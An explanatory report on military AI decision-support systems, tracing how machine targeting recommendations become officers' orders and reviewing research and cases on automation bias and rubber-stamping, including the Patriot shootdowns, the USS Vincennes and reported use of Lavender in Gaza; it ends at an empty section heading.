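# Officers Relaying AI Recommendations as Their Own Orders

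## How a machine's recommendation becomes an officer's order

Armed forces use software to process more drone video, satellite images, intercepted radio traffic and supply records than their staffs could review. Some of this software also marks a building as a likely enemy headquarters, ranks targets or drafts several plans for crossing a river, and an officer decides what to do with the result. If the officer accepts it, subordinates receive an order under the officer's name and usually learn nothing about the software's role.

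Commanders have long worked from drafts their staffs prepared, and few large orders are the unaided work of the person who signs them. Now a machine may produce the draft or the judgment behind it.

### Decision-support systems and autonomous weapons

A decision-support system is software that gives military staff assessments, ranked options or recommendations that a person may accept or reject. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), an experiment on how cadets at the US Military Academy use machine advice, takes much the same definition from earlier technical work and notes that most military systems of this kind are still in development, though some are already in the field. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) sorts the uses that governments and companies have proposed into three groups. Awareness includes mapping friendly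 and enemy forces. Planning and execution includes resupply, choosing artillery targets and pairing them with weapons, and generating courses of action. Prediction includes forecasting when a vehicle will break down or whether a rival is preparing for war. Many products do several of these at once.

An autonomous weapon, unlike a decision support system, selects and attacks targets without further human action once a person has activated it. Probasco and colleagues draw the boundary at physical control. By their definition, software that guides a missile in the last stage of its flight or steers a swarm of drones is not decision support, because nobody is using it to make a decision.

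Directive 3000.09 contains the Pentagon's main rules on lethal autonomy. *AI Decision Support Systems*, a policy memo by Rosen and Anderson-Samways, says the directive covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons but not systems that analyse intelligence, generate target recommendations or present ranked courses of action. They attribute the gap to a presumption, flawed in their view, that such systems preserve human judgment because they only shape the use of force and do not execute it. Whether the presumption is flawed depends on what the people between the machine and the weapon do, and on how much each of them knows.

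### Recommendations and orders

A recommendation is an output that proposes an action or a judgment but has no authority of its own, so ignoring it is not disobedience. "Strike this building at dawn" is a recommendation when a machine produces it. So is "this building is a command post", because it proposes a judgment for the staff to treat as settled and plan around.

An order is a direction from someone with authority, and subordinates have a duty to carry it out if it is lawful. Orders pass down the chain of command, the line of authority from the senior commander to the individual soldier, and reports pass up it. A recommendation and an order can have identical wording, so a sentence that appears on a screen as a proposal may go out over the radio a minute later as an order.

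A relaying officer is an officer who turns a machine's recommendation into an order, or into an official report, under his or her own name. Endorsement is the approval that the officer's name, rank or signature conveys to subordinates, whether the officer spent an hour on the evidence or two seconds. Origin means where the content of an order was first produced, as distinct from who issued it.

### One target, followed to the gun

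In a hypothetical case, a brigade is fighting on the edge of a town. Its decision-support system takes in drone video, satellite images and intercepted radio signals, and flags a two-storey building as an enemy command post with 78 per cent confidence. The entry lists the grounds: vehicles arriving on three successive nights, radio emissions from somewhere within 200 metres, and an aerial on the roof in a nine-day-old satellite image. The system has added a judgment that was not in the raw data. It does not list other explanations for the same signs, though a clinic, for example, may also have cars outside at night and an aerial on the roof. At this point nobody is obliged to act on the flag, and it has no effect unless someone does.

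An intelligence analyst opens the entry, watches two of the video clips and accepts the flag, which adds the analyst's name and the status "confirmed". The 78 per cent confidence figure is lost at this step because the brigade's target list has a column for the type of target but none for confidence. The analyst could reject the flag or ask for a fresh image, and is better placed to do so than anyone later in the process because the clips, dates and confidence figure are all on one screen.

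Next, a staff officer planning the following day's artillery fire adds a target number, grid reference, priority, time and type of shell to the entry for the confirmed command post, and estimates the likely harm to civilians nearby. Some of this new information takes care to produce. The sources and the age of the satellite image remain only in the intelligence file. The staff officer or a legal adviser reviewing the plan could open that file and send the target back. But the entry they see reads "command post, confirmed", so they have no particular reason to look.

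A major then reads and approves the plan, which has eleven targets, and orders a battery (a unit of perhaps six guns) to fire on the building at 05:40. The battery now has a duty to fire, whereas everyone who handled the target before the order could have dropped it without disobeying anybody. The order omits the reasons and keeps what the battery needs: the location, the shell, the number of rounds and the time. The major or the major's superior can cancel it up to the moment of firing.

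At the battery, a fire direction centre converts the grid reference into settings for the guns, mainly a bearing, an elevation and a propellant charge. The crew apply the settings, load and fire. They are the last people who could prevent the shot, by refusing the order or by halting the gun for a safety fault. They cannot see the building, and they cannot tell from the settings whether it is a headquarters or a clinic.

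Every person in the sequence can stop the shot, but each has less evidence to go on than the person before. The analyst has most of the evidence but no authority over the guns, and the major who has that authority sees only a one-line summary.

Little of this thinning is unique to AI. For more than a century, gunners have fired at map references without seeing the target, and a crew that had to study the intelligence before each round would fire too slowly to help the infantry waiting for it. The arrangement works because each level does its own check and the next level relies on it. AI changes the first level, where the assessment is made. If the analyst had built the assessment by hand over several days, the major could telephone someone who knew about the doubts over the aerial. When the system has built it, the person who answers may know only that the system flagged the building and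 that two clips looked about right.

The example also contains two very different machine calculations. The fire direction computer calculates a trajectory from the known behaviour of shells, and a second computer, or a gunner with printed tables, can check the result. The flag is an inference about what strangers are doing inside a building. Probasco and colleagues call for additional scrutiny of machine predictions unless they rest on well-understood physical laws and directly applicable data, and give the impact point of a ballistic missile as an example that meets this test. They are writing about forecasts, but the same distinction applies to identifying a target. A crew may have excellent reasons to trust the firing data but no way to judge the flag that led to the gun being aimed at that building.

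Procedures can keep people aware of the machine's role for longer than this. In an illustrative case that Rosen and Anderson-Samways describe, a system gives analysts a ranked list of targets, with confidence levels, sourcing and a collateral damage estimate for each. A targeting analyst selects one and asks for strike options, and the system pairs available platforms with munitions. When new intelligence indicates that the target is about to move, the analyst asks for options that use only forces already on station. The system provides a revised course of action with a new damage estimate and a note that the available munition has a larger blast radius. The authorising commander and a military lawyer then help to weigh the chance that the target escapes against the greater risk to civilians. The commander almost certainly knows of the machine's role and sees its uncertainty stated. However,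 the case ends with the decision to strike and does not cover what the people who release the weapon would learn.

### Who issued the order

In the gun-battery example, the system produced the central claim that the building was a command post, the major authorised the strike, and the battery carried it out. A single order can also combine human and machine content. Here, the staff officer chose the time and the shell. In the case from Rosen and Anderson-Samways, the system also proposes the weapon, so more of the content comes from the machine, but the authority remains entirely human.

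The order therefore came from both the major, who issued it, and the software, which supplied its main content.

The order in the example is authentic, because the major gave it, had the authority to give it and meant it. Armies guard against forged orders and impersonation with passwords, signatures and calls back to confirm. If an enemy cloned the major's voice and told the battery to fire, a call to the real major would expose the fraud. In the example, the major would truthfully confirm the order. The order rightly passes every check of authenticity, because these checks establish who issued an order, not where it originated.

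The major has not lied to anyone either. Issuing an order does not normally imply that the officer thought of it, and soldiers know that staffs write plans. The major may have seen only a confirmed target in a plan, and so may be relaying a machine's recommendation without knowing it. The analyst did something similar one level down by passing on the system's judgment as a confirmed assessment under a human name.

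### Systems in use in late 2026

The main American decision-support system is the Maven Smart System, built by the software company Palantir. It grew out of Project Maven, a Pentagon AI programme that began about a decade ago. It combines object detection from drone video with satellite imagery, troop records and logistics data (Vincent 2026, *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access*), and commanders use it to follow a battle and to find and process targets. It makes this work much faster. Kahn and colleagues cite earlier research on the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, which used Maven and a staff of twenty to match the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq that had needed more than two thousand people.

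About 50,000 people had used the Maven Smart System in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September, according to *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026). Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, credited it with helping US forces to strike 13,000 targets in the first 38 days of the war against Iran, or roughly 340 a day. Its newer uses also include logistics, readiness and budgeting, according to Stanley in *Cameron Stanley* (Edwards, 2026). *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (Croxton, 2026) reported that it had replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems for analysing data. In March, the deputy defense secretary, Steve Feinberg, ordered the department to make Maven a program of record, a formal and lasting acquisition programme, by the end of the fiscal year.

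Since 1 October, authorised Marines at every level of the covered commands have been able to get their own accounts. So in the gun-battery example, a subordinate headquarters with an account may be able to look up some of the material behind an order. Even with an account, a given soldier may still not have access to the relevant file, or time to read it before 05:40.

Outside the unit, responsibility for the system has become harder to trace. Maven now belongs to the Pentagon's Super Intelligence Office, formerly the Chief Digital and AI Office. In late November, *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) reported that Pentagon spokespersons would not confirm who directs the programme.

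Kahn and colleagues list systems used by other armed forces. Ukraine has Delta, GisArta and Kropyva, which consolidate sensor data and offer recommendations. Israel has used Gospel and Lavender to generate targeting recommendations in Gaza.

American staffs also have general-purpose chatbots, through a Pentagon portal called GenAI.mil. It opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini, and the department added versions of OpenAI's ChatGPT and of Grok on 31 August 2026 (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). Anthropic's Claude is absent because the company wanted contract terms barring its use for mass surveillance of Americans or in lethal autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon demanded freedom to use the model for any lawful purpose. The portal is open to about three million military and civilian staff, and more than two million people used it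 in one week (Graham, 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*).

These chatbots are cleared for sensitive but unclassified data, and the department intends ChatGPT for document work in planning, policy, logistics and administration. This work is far removed from listing targets, but when a captain signs a movement order that a chatbot drafted, the order still comes from a machine and is issued by a human, like the order to the battery. The same is true of reports sent up the chain of command and outside it. Pentagon officials have boasted of using GenAI.mil to generate reports to Congress (Hale, 2026, *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports*), which legislators receive under the department's name.

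## Automation bias: accepting a machine's advice when it is wrong

In the gun-battery example, the analyst watched two video clips and confirmed the system's flag. Suppose one of the clips showed people carrying patients through the front door on stretchers. The analyst would then have confirmed the building as a command post despite evidence that it was a clinic. Psychologists call this automation bias, which means accepting a machine's output, or its failure to raise an alert, when available evidence shows that the machine is wrong.

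The analyst's mistake is an error of commission, acting on wrong advice. An error of omission is failing to act because the machine gave no alert. The staff officer planning the strike would make one by assuming no civilians were nearby because the software gave no warning, although the map on the wall marked a school across the road. Errors of omission are probably harder to find afterwards, because no recommendation is on file to question.

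People can also mishandle contrary evidence in different ways. In *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026) call the bias weak when a person never looks at that evidence and strong when a person looks but follows the machine anyway. An analyst who skipped the clip with the stretchers would show weak bias, which they regard as a form of negligence. An analyst who saw the stretchers but decided that the system must know better would show strong bias.

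Jovchevski and colleagues answer the objection that strong bias is not really a bias, since a person who is unsure may be sensible to defer. They cite a 2025 experiment by Rosbach and others, in which 28 pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue images. In 67 of 560 estimates made with AI help, the experts dropped their own figure for a conflicting one from the AI. The change improved the estimate 29 times and replaced a correct estimate with a wrong one 38 times, about 7 per cent of the 560. Rosbach and others did not record how confident the experts were. Jovchevski and colleagues think this does not matter, because the test is whether people relied on the system more than its performance warranted. On that test, the experts did slightly worse than if they had ignored the AI.

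### Justified reliance and obedience to a procedure

Acting on a wrong output is automation bias only if the contrary evidence was within reach. Jovchevski and colleagues take this to mean that someone with the right training could recognise the evidence with proper effort and without unreasonable burden. The crew who shell the clinic are not showing automation bias, because they receive only a bearing and an elevation, and neither contradicts the flag. The major is a borderline case. The intelligence file was available, but the plan listed eleven targets and marked this one "confirmed". Automation bias is therefore mostly a risk for people who work close to the evidence, because everyone further down the chain receives the analyst's error as an ordinary fact.

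Following an accurate system's advice can also be the right decision when the advice turns out to be wrong. If software is correct 99 times in 100 at a task that people get right 90 times in 100, and nobody has the means to check it, following it is the better policy and the occasional error is bad luck. Following it becomes automation bias if evidence in plain view showed that the advice was wrong. The outcome of a strike, even a civilian's death, therefore does not prove whether the analyst was biased or careful.

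Some people follow a machine because their organisation tells them to. If standing procedures instruct staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, Kahn and colleagues attribute the over-reliance to the senior people who wrote the procedures. They also exclude from automation bias approvals by analysts who had no time to verify anything. Staff can be under pressure to follow a machine even without a written rule. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a survey of Canadian judges and lawyers, many of whom did not think risk-assessment software particularly reliable but preferred to use it because it lowered their own professional risk. An officer who expects an inquiry after rejecting a flag that proves right, but not after accepting one that proves wrong, has a similar incentive. Training analysts to be more sceptical will do little in any of these situations, because their beliefs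 about the machine are not the problem.

### The 1999 flight-simulator experiment

Jovchevski and colleagues describe a 1992 simulator study in which an automated checklist wrongly instructed pilots to shut down an engine that was not on fire. Three-quarters of them shut it down, compared with a quarter of pilots using a traditional checklist. In 1999, the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published what Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) called the first direct comparison of cockpit tasks with and without a computer aid.

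Skitka details the design in *Automation*, her final report to NASA on this research. Eighty students flew a simple desktop simulator. They used a joystick to follow a moving target, watched four gauges, and pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed a marked point on a map. Over eight trials of about eight minutes each, 100 events required a response.

Half the students had an automated aid that gave them alerts about events and instructions. It failed twelve times, missing six events and giving six instructions that contradicted the gauges or the map. The experimenters had told these students that the aid could fail and that the gauges and map, which were on the same screen, were always right.

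| Average per student | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Events missed, of the six on which the aid was silent | 2.44 (41%) | 0.18 (3%) |
| Wrong instructions followed, of six | 3.92 (65%) | none given |
| Correct responses to the other 88 events | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.67 | 83.68 |

Only one student in the aided group followed none of the wrong instructions, and almost a quarter followed all six. The students with the aid still did better overall than those without it. But their average score of 88.67 was almost the same as the 88 they would have scored by always obeying the aid, so they added almost nothing as a check on it. They lost about five points by mishandling events on which the aid was right, and gained between five and six by catching some of its failures.

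These students underestimated the aid's reliability, putting it at about 82 per cent when it had announced 94 per cent of events. Professional pilots showed a similar gap between belief and behaviour in another simulation that Aviation Today described. Nearly all of them shut down an engine after a false fire warning, then said in a questionnaire that such a warning was not enough to diagnose a fire. Officers' statements about their own caution with AI are therefore weak evidence of how they will use it.

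Skitka, Mosier and Burdick offered several explanations, according to Aviation Today. People take the route that needs the least thought, they make less effort when they share a task, and they tend to treat a computer as an authority. The data give some support to the explanation about sharing, because students who felt the aid had taken over responsibility for monitoring made more errors of both kinds. This is only a correlation, and the students were earning course credit in a laboratory where mistakes had no consequences.

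In a follow-up experiment with 144 students, Skitka tested some obvious remedies. Adding a second crew member made no difference to either kind of error, and neither did telling students that they must verify each instruction or displaying the word "Verify" beside it. Explaining the bias to students reduced the number of wrong instructions they followed from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six, but they missed just as many unannounced events. The result for pairs is discouraging for military staffs, which rely on several people looking at a target. The second student could at least see all the gauges, whereas a major who approves a fire plan sees less than the analyst did.

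Automation bias also occurs in medicine. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, an experiment by Lyell and colleagues with 120 final-year medical students, found both kinds of error when prescribing software gave wrong alerts or none. Correct alerts greatly reduced prescribing errors. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a research review by Parasuraman and Manzey, found that experts also become complacent about automation and that simple practice does not eliminate this complacency.

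### Why a more accurate system can produce more of these errors

Checking a machine's advice takes time and attention. If the machine is nearly always right, nearly every check confirms its advice, and people who notice this begin to check less. People using a machine that often fails keep checking. Kahn and colleagues quote a review by Lyell and Coiera, who found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with constantly accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. Because this compares steady with unsteady accuracy, some of the effect may come from the steadiness rather than from how accurate the automation was.

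More bias does not have to mean more mistakes in total. The number of wrong outputs that users accept is the number of outputs, multiplied by the share that are wrong, multiplied by the share of wrong ones that users fail to catch. Some invented figures show how these can pull against each other:

| Flags | Share wrong | Wrong flags | Share of wrong flags accepted | Wrong flags accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
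| 1,000 | 10% | 100 | 30% | 30 |
| 1,000 | 5% | 50 | 80% | 40 |
| 1,000 | 2% | 20 | 80% | 16 |
| 10,000 | 2% | 200 | 80% | 160 |

In this example, halving the error rate increases the number of wrong flags the headquarters accepts, because users stop catching most of the errors that remain. A fivefold improvement reduces that number despite the loss of checking. But if the headquarters responds to the better system by processing ten times as many flags, it accepts more wrong ones than it did with the poor system. The last row is the most worrying because armed forces buy this software largely for speed and volume.

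### West Point cadets and the public

Most of the older experiments used students, pilots or medical staff. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults in nine countries on a military task. Participants decided whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy, received advice, and could then change their answer. Among people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, the predicted chance of changing an answer after AI advice was 20 per cent. It rose to 25 per cent among those with a little more background and fell to 16 per cent among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the overconfidence of beginners, who know enough to trust a technology but not enough to see its limits. Their measure counts changes after both good and bad advice, so it shows how much people relied on AI but not how often they were wrong to do so.

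Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point in May 2025. They emailed 529 cadets on a compulsory international relations course, and 236 completed the survey in return for a tiny amount of course credit. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the nine-country sample who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

Each participant learned to tell the two sides' aircraft apart by wing taper, wing tip shape and tail shape. Participants completed five practice rounds with feedback, then ten scored rounds in which they had seven or ten seconds to look at a partly hidden aircraft. After answering, they usually received a recommendation labelled as coming from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst. The label also described the adviser as either extensively tested and trained or still undergoing testing. The advice was correct at random.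 When no advice came, the first answer stood.

To measure automation bias, Kahn and colleagues used only the five easier rounds, in which participants could check the advice against the picture. The cadets switched to a wrong AI answer in 20 of 516 trials (3.9 per cent), compared with 143 of 1,592 (9.0 per cent) for members of the public.

These percentages understate how often people followed wrong advice, because they are calculated from all the AI-advice trials analysed, including those in which the AI was right. For example, if the AI is wrong in 50 of 100 trials and a participant follows the wrong advice in four, the rate is 4 per cent of all trials but 8 per cent of those with wrong advice. A statistical model restricted to wrong advice predicts a rate of 8.3 per cent for cadets (95 per cent confidence interval 4.4 to 12.1) and 18.2 per cent for the public (15.0 to 21.3). By both measures,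 cadets made this error about half as often as the public.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice at similar rates, in 44.4 per cent of trials for cadets and 45.1 per cent for the public. They treat this as algorithm aversion, meaning rejecting a machine's advice when it is right, or giving it less weight than equally good human advice. The figures are hard to accept as a measure of distrust. They are again percentages of all trials with AI advice, and only about half of those had correct advice, so they imply that participants kept their original answer after roughly nine in ten correct recommendations. But the cadets had identified 77 per cent of the practice aircraft unaided, so they must often have been right before the advice came.

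The likely explanation is that cadets who answered correctly, learned that the AI agreed and kept their answer were counted as having rejected correct advice. With 236 cadets, five easy rounds each and AI advice in four of the nine experimental conditions, the design should produce about 524 trials. The analysis has 516, so Kahn and colleagues could have removed few, if any, of the trials in which the AI agreed with the cadet. They concede that their measure cannot separate distrust of the system from confidence in a first answer.

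The AI label made almost no difference to the cadets, who changed 6.5 per cent of their answers after AI advice and 6.1 per cent after human advice. The description of the adviser mattered more. They changed 8.5 per cent of answers when it was described as "extensively" tested and 4.6 per cent when it was not, although both advisers were wrong equally often. Kahn and colleagues see this as well-calibrated trust, and in ordinary life it would be, because tested systems tend to be better. But a staff officer whose headquarters describes a new targeting system as thoroughly tested may, like the cadets, rely on that description when it is no guide to whether the advice is right.

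Other people do respond to whether advice is labelled as coming from an AI or a human. Jovchevski and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment by Klingbeil and others in which participants decided whether to cooperate with a stranger after seeing the stranger's past choices. Among those who thought the stranger was very likely to let them down, 6 per cent cooperated without advice and 44 per cent cooperated when an AI recommended it. The same recommendation from a human expert had no significant effect.

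It is unclear why the cadets did better. West Point teaches all cadets about AI, and they scored well above the public on knowledge of it. But neither this background nor skill in the practice rounds predicted errors once the model accounted for a person's group. The public took the survey in 2022, mostly before ordinary people had used a chatbot, and the cadets took it three years later. Kahn and colleagues argue that the task does not depend on knowledge of technology, which is true of recognising a tail fin but less obviously true of deciding whether to believe an AI. The groups also differed in sex and nationality, but of these the model adjusted only for sex.

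The experiment could not detect errors of omission, because participants could revise an answer only after receiving advice. It also lasted about twelve minutes, so it could not show whether people stop checking a system after months of finding it right nearly every time. The participants were cadets, not yet officers, and they did the analyst's job, with the picture in front of them. The result is encouraging about how future officers may handle evidence they can see, but the experiment did not test a commander who approves a target from a one-line summary.

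### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, the US Army's Patriot air and missile defence system shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three aircrew. The two aircraft were among the eleven targets that US Patriot units fired on in that campaign. In *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, Hawley (2007), an engineering psychologist who worked on the Army's review of the human causes, diagnosed automation bias. The case has since become a standard example of the bias.

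The system had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. Whether the crew were biased depends on what else they could have known. Friendly aircraft are supposed to answer a coded radio query, but the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, found that this identification system had performed very poorly. It also found that a Patriot battery could be "very much alone", with weak links to other radars. So two sources that should have contradicted the classification were unreliable or missing. But Jovchevski and colleagues, drawing on an earlier analysis, write that operators had noticed that some of their displays were incorrect.

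The crews also had a general reason to doubt the system's alarms. When most of the traffic is friendly, a classifier can be right about almost every aircraft it tracks and still be wrong in a large share of its alarms. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the campaign, while Patriot engaged nine enemy missiles. Misclassifying only one sortie in about 20,000 as a missile would produce two false targets among eleven.

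But the Defense Science Board found that Patriot's operating protocol was largely automatic and that the Army's operators were "trained to trust the system's software". Earlier tests had shown that Patriot could misclassify aircraft, but Hawley says operator training never included this information. He traces the operators' failings to choices that designers, trainers and commanders had made years before, and warns against blaming the crews too much. On the strict definition of automation bias, much of what happened to the Tornado resulted from the crew following their training, though automation bias may also have contributed.

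*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) recounts the F/A-18 case. After the loss of the Tornado, commanders kept their launchers on standby so that someone would take a second look before any shot. Electromagnetic interference then caused the system to report a ballistic missile that did not exist. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare. But the battalion's batteries were in automatic mode, in which a ready launcher fires unless a person stops it. One fired, and the missile's own seeker locked onto the F/A-18.

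The director had believed the false track enough to prepare for it, but had not decided to fire on it. The fatal mistake was misjudging what the order would make the equipment do. An Army board recommended a reprimand because it found enough evidence to abort the missile in flight. If the board was right, the failure to abort fits the definition of automation bias. Hawley calls the finding hindsight and argues that the crews in both incidents did what the Army had trained them to do.

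The Patriot cases mainly show how much commanders decide before any target appears, by choosing the operating mode, the training and what crews learn about known faults. The cases also show that a human step added for safety can fail if the person taking it misunderstands the machine. They cannot show how often officers accept wrong classifications, because a list of shootdowns leaves out the times a crew caught the error.

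### The USS Vincennes in 1988

The US Navy's AEGIS combat system, which tracks aircraft and guides missiles from warships, has automatic functions much like Patriot's, but the Navy used them differently from the Army. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) reports that the Navy involved several qualified sailors in identifying an aircraft even when the system could do it alone, and that its training material warned that the equipment might be faulty. In 2002, the Army's guidance made automatic engagement the default for Patriot.

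In 1988 the Navy cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing nearly 300 people. According to Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, the ship's AEGIS combat system correctly identified a civilian aircraft that was climbing, but the crew reported a military aircraft that was descending. The ship was fighting Iranian vessels at the time, intelligence had warned of an attack that weekend, and an Iraqi jet had hit another American warship, the USS Stark, the year before.

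This was clearly not automation bias, since the crew did not accept the machine's output. It is less clear that it was algorithm aversion. Kahn and colleagues write that the crew rejected the correct output. According to the more cautious 2024 account, the crew did not seem to recognise the information. A sailor who reads "climbing" and decides that the computer is wrong distrusts it, but a frightened sailor who expects an attack and misreads the display may trust it completely.

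The effect on a commander is the same, because the commander hears the false report from a person while the correct data stay on a screen. The Vincennes incident is therefore a warning against treating human judgment as a safe substitute for a machine's output. It is weaker support for trusting a modern targeting system, because AEGIS only had to measure the aircraft's climb, while a targeting system has to infer what a building is used for.

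## Rubber-stamping: approval without evaluation, and the reports from Gaza and Iran

Suppose the brigade's system in the gun-battery example produces 200 flags in an eight-hour shift, and one analyst has to review them all. The analyst has seen the software mistake clinics for command posts and does not trust it. But the analyst has less than two and a half minutes for each flag, and headquarters expects a full target list by evening, so the analyst confirms all 200.

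Rubber-stamping means giving formal approval without an evaluation that could have led to refusal. Officials did this long before computers, for example when they signed stacks of permits unread. Decision-support systems make it more likely in a headquarters because software can produce recommendations much faster than the staff can examine them, but a person must still approve them.

### What a real approval needs

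To evaluate a recommendation, a person needs time, access to the evidence, competence and the freedom to refuse.

The time needed to evaluate a recommendation depends on what has to be checked. A gunner can see in seconds that a grid reference lies in the sea. Finding out that a building is a clinic may require watching an hour of old video and requesting a new image. If the image takes a day to arrive, the officer can't properly approve the recommendation until then.

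Access means being able to see what the recommendation is based on. More time would not have helped the major in the example, because the plan contained only the words "command post, confirmed".

Competence includes knowing how to read a satellite image and how the software tends to go wrong. The Patriot crews of 2003 lacked the second kind of knowledge because their training left out the system's known misclassifications.

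A reviewer is free to refuse a recommendation if a refusal stops it, or at least sends it to someone who will look again, and if refusing brings the reviewer no more work or trouble than approving. A commander can take this freedom away without forbidding refusals, for example by setting a daily quota of approved targets or by requiring analysts to justify every rejection in writing while letting them approve with one click.

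An officer who has all of these may still sign without reading. But an outsider can check staffing, access rights and quotas much more easily than how hard the officer was thinking. If one of them is missing, a conscientious officer cannot make up for it by trying harder.

The major may still rely on the analyst's check instead of repeating it. This fails when each person assumes that somebody else evaluated the target, because the file then records everyone's approval although nobody evaluated it. The analyst confirms a flag quickly because a legal adviser will see the plan, the adviser passes the plan because the analyst confirmed the target, and the major signs because both of them approved.

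Rubber-stamping differs from automation bias, although the same person can be guilty of both. The analyst with 200 flags is rubber-stamping without automation bias, approving the machine's output despite distrusting it. An analyst who weighs the clip with the stretchers and still defers to the system is not rubber-stamping, because the evaluation could have ended in a refusal.

An organisation can require rubber-stamping even from people with sound judgment. If the software is good, many of their approvals will be correct. But their signatures add nothing to the software's accuracy, though people further down the chain may believe they do.

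### What review times and approval rates reveal

Nobody can directly observe whether an officer evaluated a target, but arithmetic can sometimes show that the officer could not have. The most widely reported figures come from Gaza, where Israel's Lavender system reportedly marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants, and one officer said they spent about 20 seconds on each name. The table shows what reviewing 37,000 names would take at different speeds.

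| Time per name | Total working time | Ten reviewers, 12 hours a day |
|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 206 hours | under 2 days |
| 5 minutes | 3,083 hours | 26 days |
| 30 minutes | 18,500 hours | 154 days |

Ten reviewers at a headquarters could not clear such a list in a week and spend half an hour on each name, whatever its procedures require, though several hundred could.

Approval rates are informative if someone also knows how often the machine is wrong. Suppose that 10 per cent of recommendations are wrong and officers approve 99 per cent of all recommendations. Out of 1,000 recommendations, 100 are wrong and officers reject ten. Even if all ten rejected recommendations are wrong, officers still approve 90 of the 100 wrong ones. If they choose the ten at random, they approve about 99 of the wrong ones.

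The share of errors that officers approve is at least 1 − (rejection rate ÷ error rate). If 2 per cent of recommendations are wrong and officers reject 1 per cent, they approve at least half of the errors. If 0.5 per cent are wrong and officers reject 1 per cent, the formula gives no useful minimum, because they may have caught every error and also rejected some sound recommendations. A 99 per cent approval rate therefore shows inadequate review if the system is poor, but is compatible with careful review if the system is very good.

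These calculations are illustrative, not a reconstruction of what happened in Gaza. Not every name that Lavender marked went to an officer for approval, and no one has published the share that officers rejected.

### Lavender and the Gospel

The figures of 37,000 names and 20 seconds originally come from *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for the Israeli magazine +972 and its Hebrew-language sister site Local Call. Yuval Abraham interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war that began in October 2023 and had worked directly with AI systems that generated targets. All six spoke anonymously.

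The officers described Lavender as a system that marks people. The Gospel, which +972 had written about four months earlier, marks buildings and other structures, and Common Dreams put its output at dozens in a single day. According to the officers, engineers trained Lavender on data about known members of the armed wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. It gave nearly everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to belong to one of these groups. The army chose the score above which a person counted as a suspect, so the number of suspects varied with that choice and peaked at 37,000.

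About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked several hundred of Lavender's selections by hand and found about 90 per cent of them correct. The army then gave officers sweeping approval to use Lavender's lists. The officers told Abraham that from then on they were not required to find out why the machine had picked someone or to look at the raw intelligence. They said they were to treat its output almost like an order, or "as if it were a human decision".

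For suspected junior militants, the one remaining check was to confirm that the target was male, which an officer could do by listening to a recording of the person's voice. The armed groups had no women in their ranks, so if a target was a woman, the machine had probably made a mistake. The officer who estimated 20 seconds per target said that he handled dozens a day this way and added nothing beyond a stamp of approval.

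At that speed, reviewing sixty names takes 20 minutes, so he probably could have spent longer on each one unless other duties filled the rest of his shift. His account suggests that the reviews were short mainly because the army had decided that nothing further needed checking, a decision that more staff would not have changed.

The remaining check, which confirmed only that the target was male, would also miss many of the errors. The officers said that Lavender sometimes marked police and civil defence workers, relatives of militants, people who shared a militant's name and nickname, and people using a phone that had once belonged to a militant. Many of these people would be men. If, say, 85 of every 100 people wrongly marked were male, a flawless check of sex would still approve those 85.

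The hand-checked sample was a real evaluation that could have led the army to reject Lavender, but it evaluated the system as a whole. If the sample was random and the checkers were right, 90 per cent correct in a sample of 400 puts the true accuracy between about 87 and 93 per cent. A general can use that range to decide whether to adopt the system, but an officer cannot use it to determine whether Lavender was right about the man whose voice is on the recording. By the officers' account, the army dropped the step at which someone might have found that out.

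The errors had severe consequences because, the officers said, the army usually attacked marked men at home, often at night with their families present. They said it used another system, called "Where's Daddy?", to learn when the men had entered the house. Two of them said the army permitted up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant in the first weeks. Officers did not always check that the man was still home before the strike, and sometimes a bomb hit a house he had already left.

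Another machine estimate may have affected how officers weighed civilian deaths. Human Rights Watch (2024) examined an Israeli tool that used mobile phone data to monitor how many civilians remained in an area. After Israel cut the power lines and blocked fuel for Gaza's only power station, many people could not charge their phones, so a crowded area could appear nearly empty. In that case, even an officer who spent an hour weighing the expected harm would have started from a wrong number.

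One officer told The Guardian, which published a parallel report, that he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. If he approved names quickly for this reason, automation bias may have contributed too. But the instruction to skip the check also applied to colleagues who did not share his confidence.

Some senior officers wanted fewer human checks. Abraham identified the commander of Unit 8200, a large Israeli signals intelligence unit, as the author of a 2021 book published under the name Brigadier General Y.S. The book described people as a bottleneck in both finding and approving new targets, and proposed a machine to relieve it.

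### The Israeli military's account and what remains in dispute

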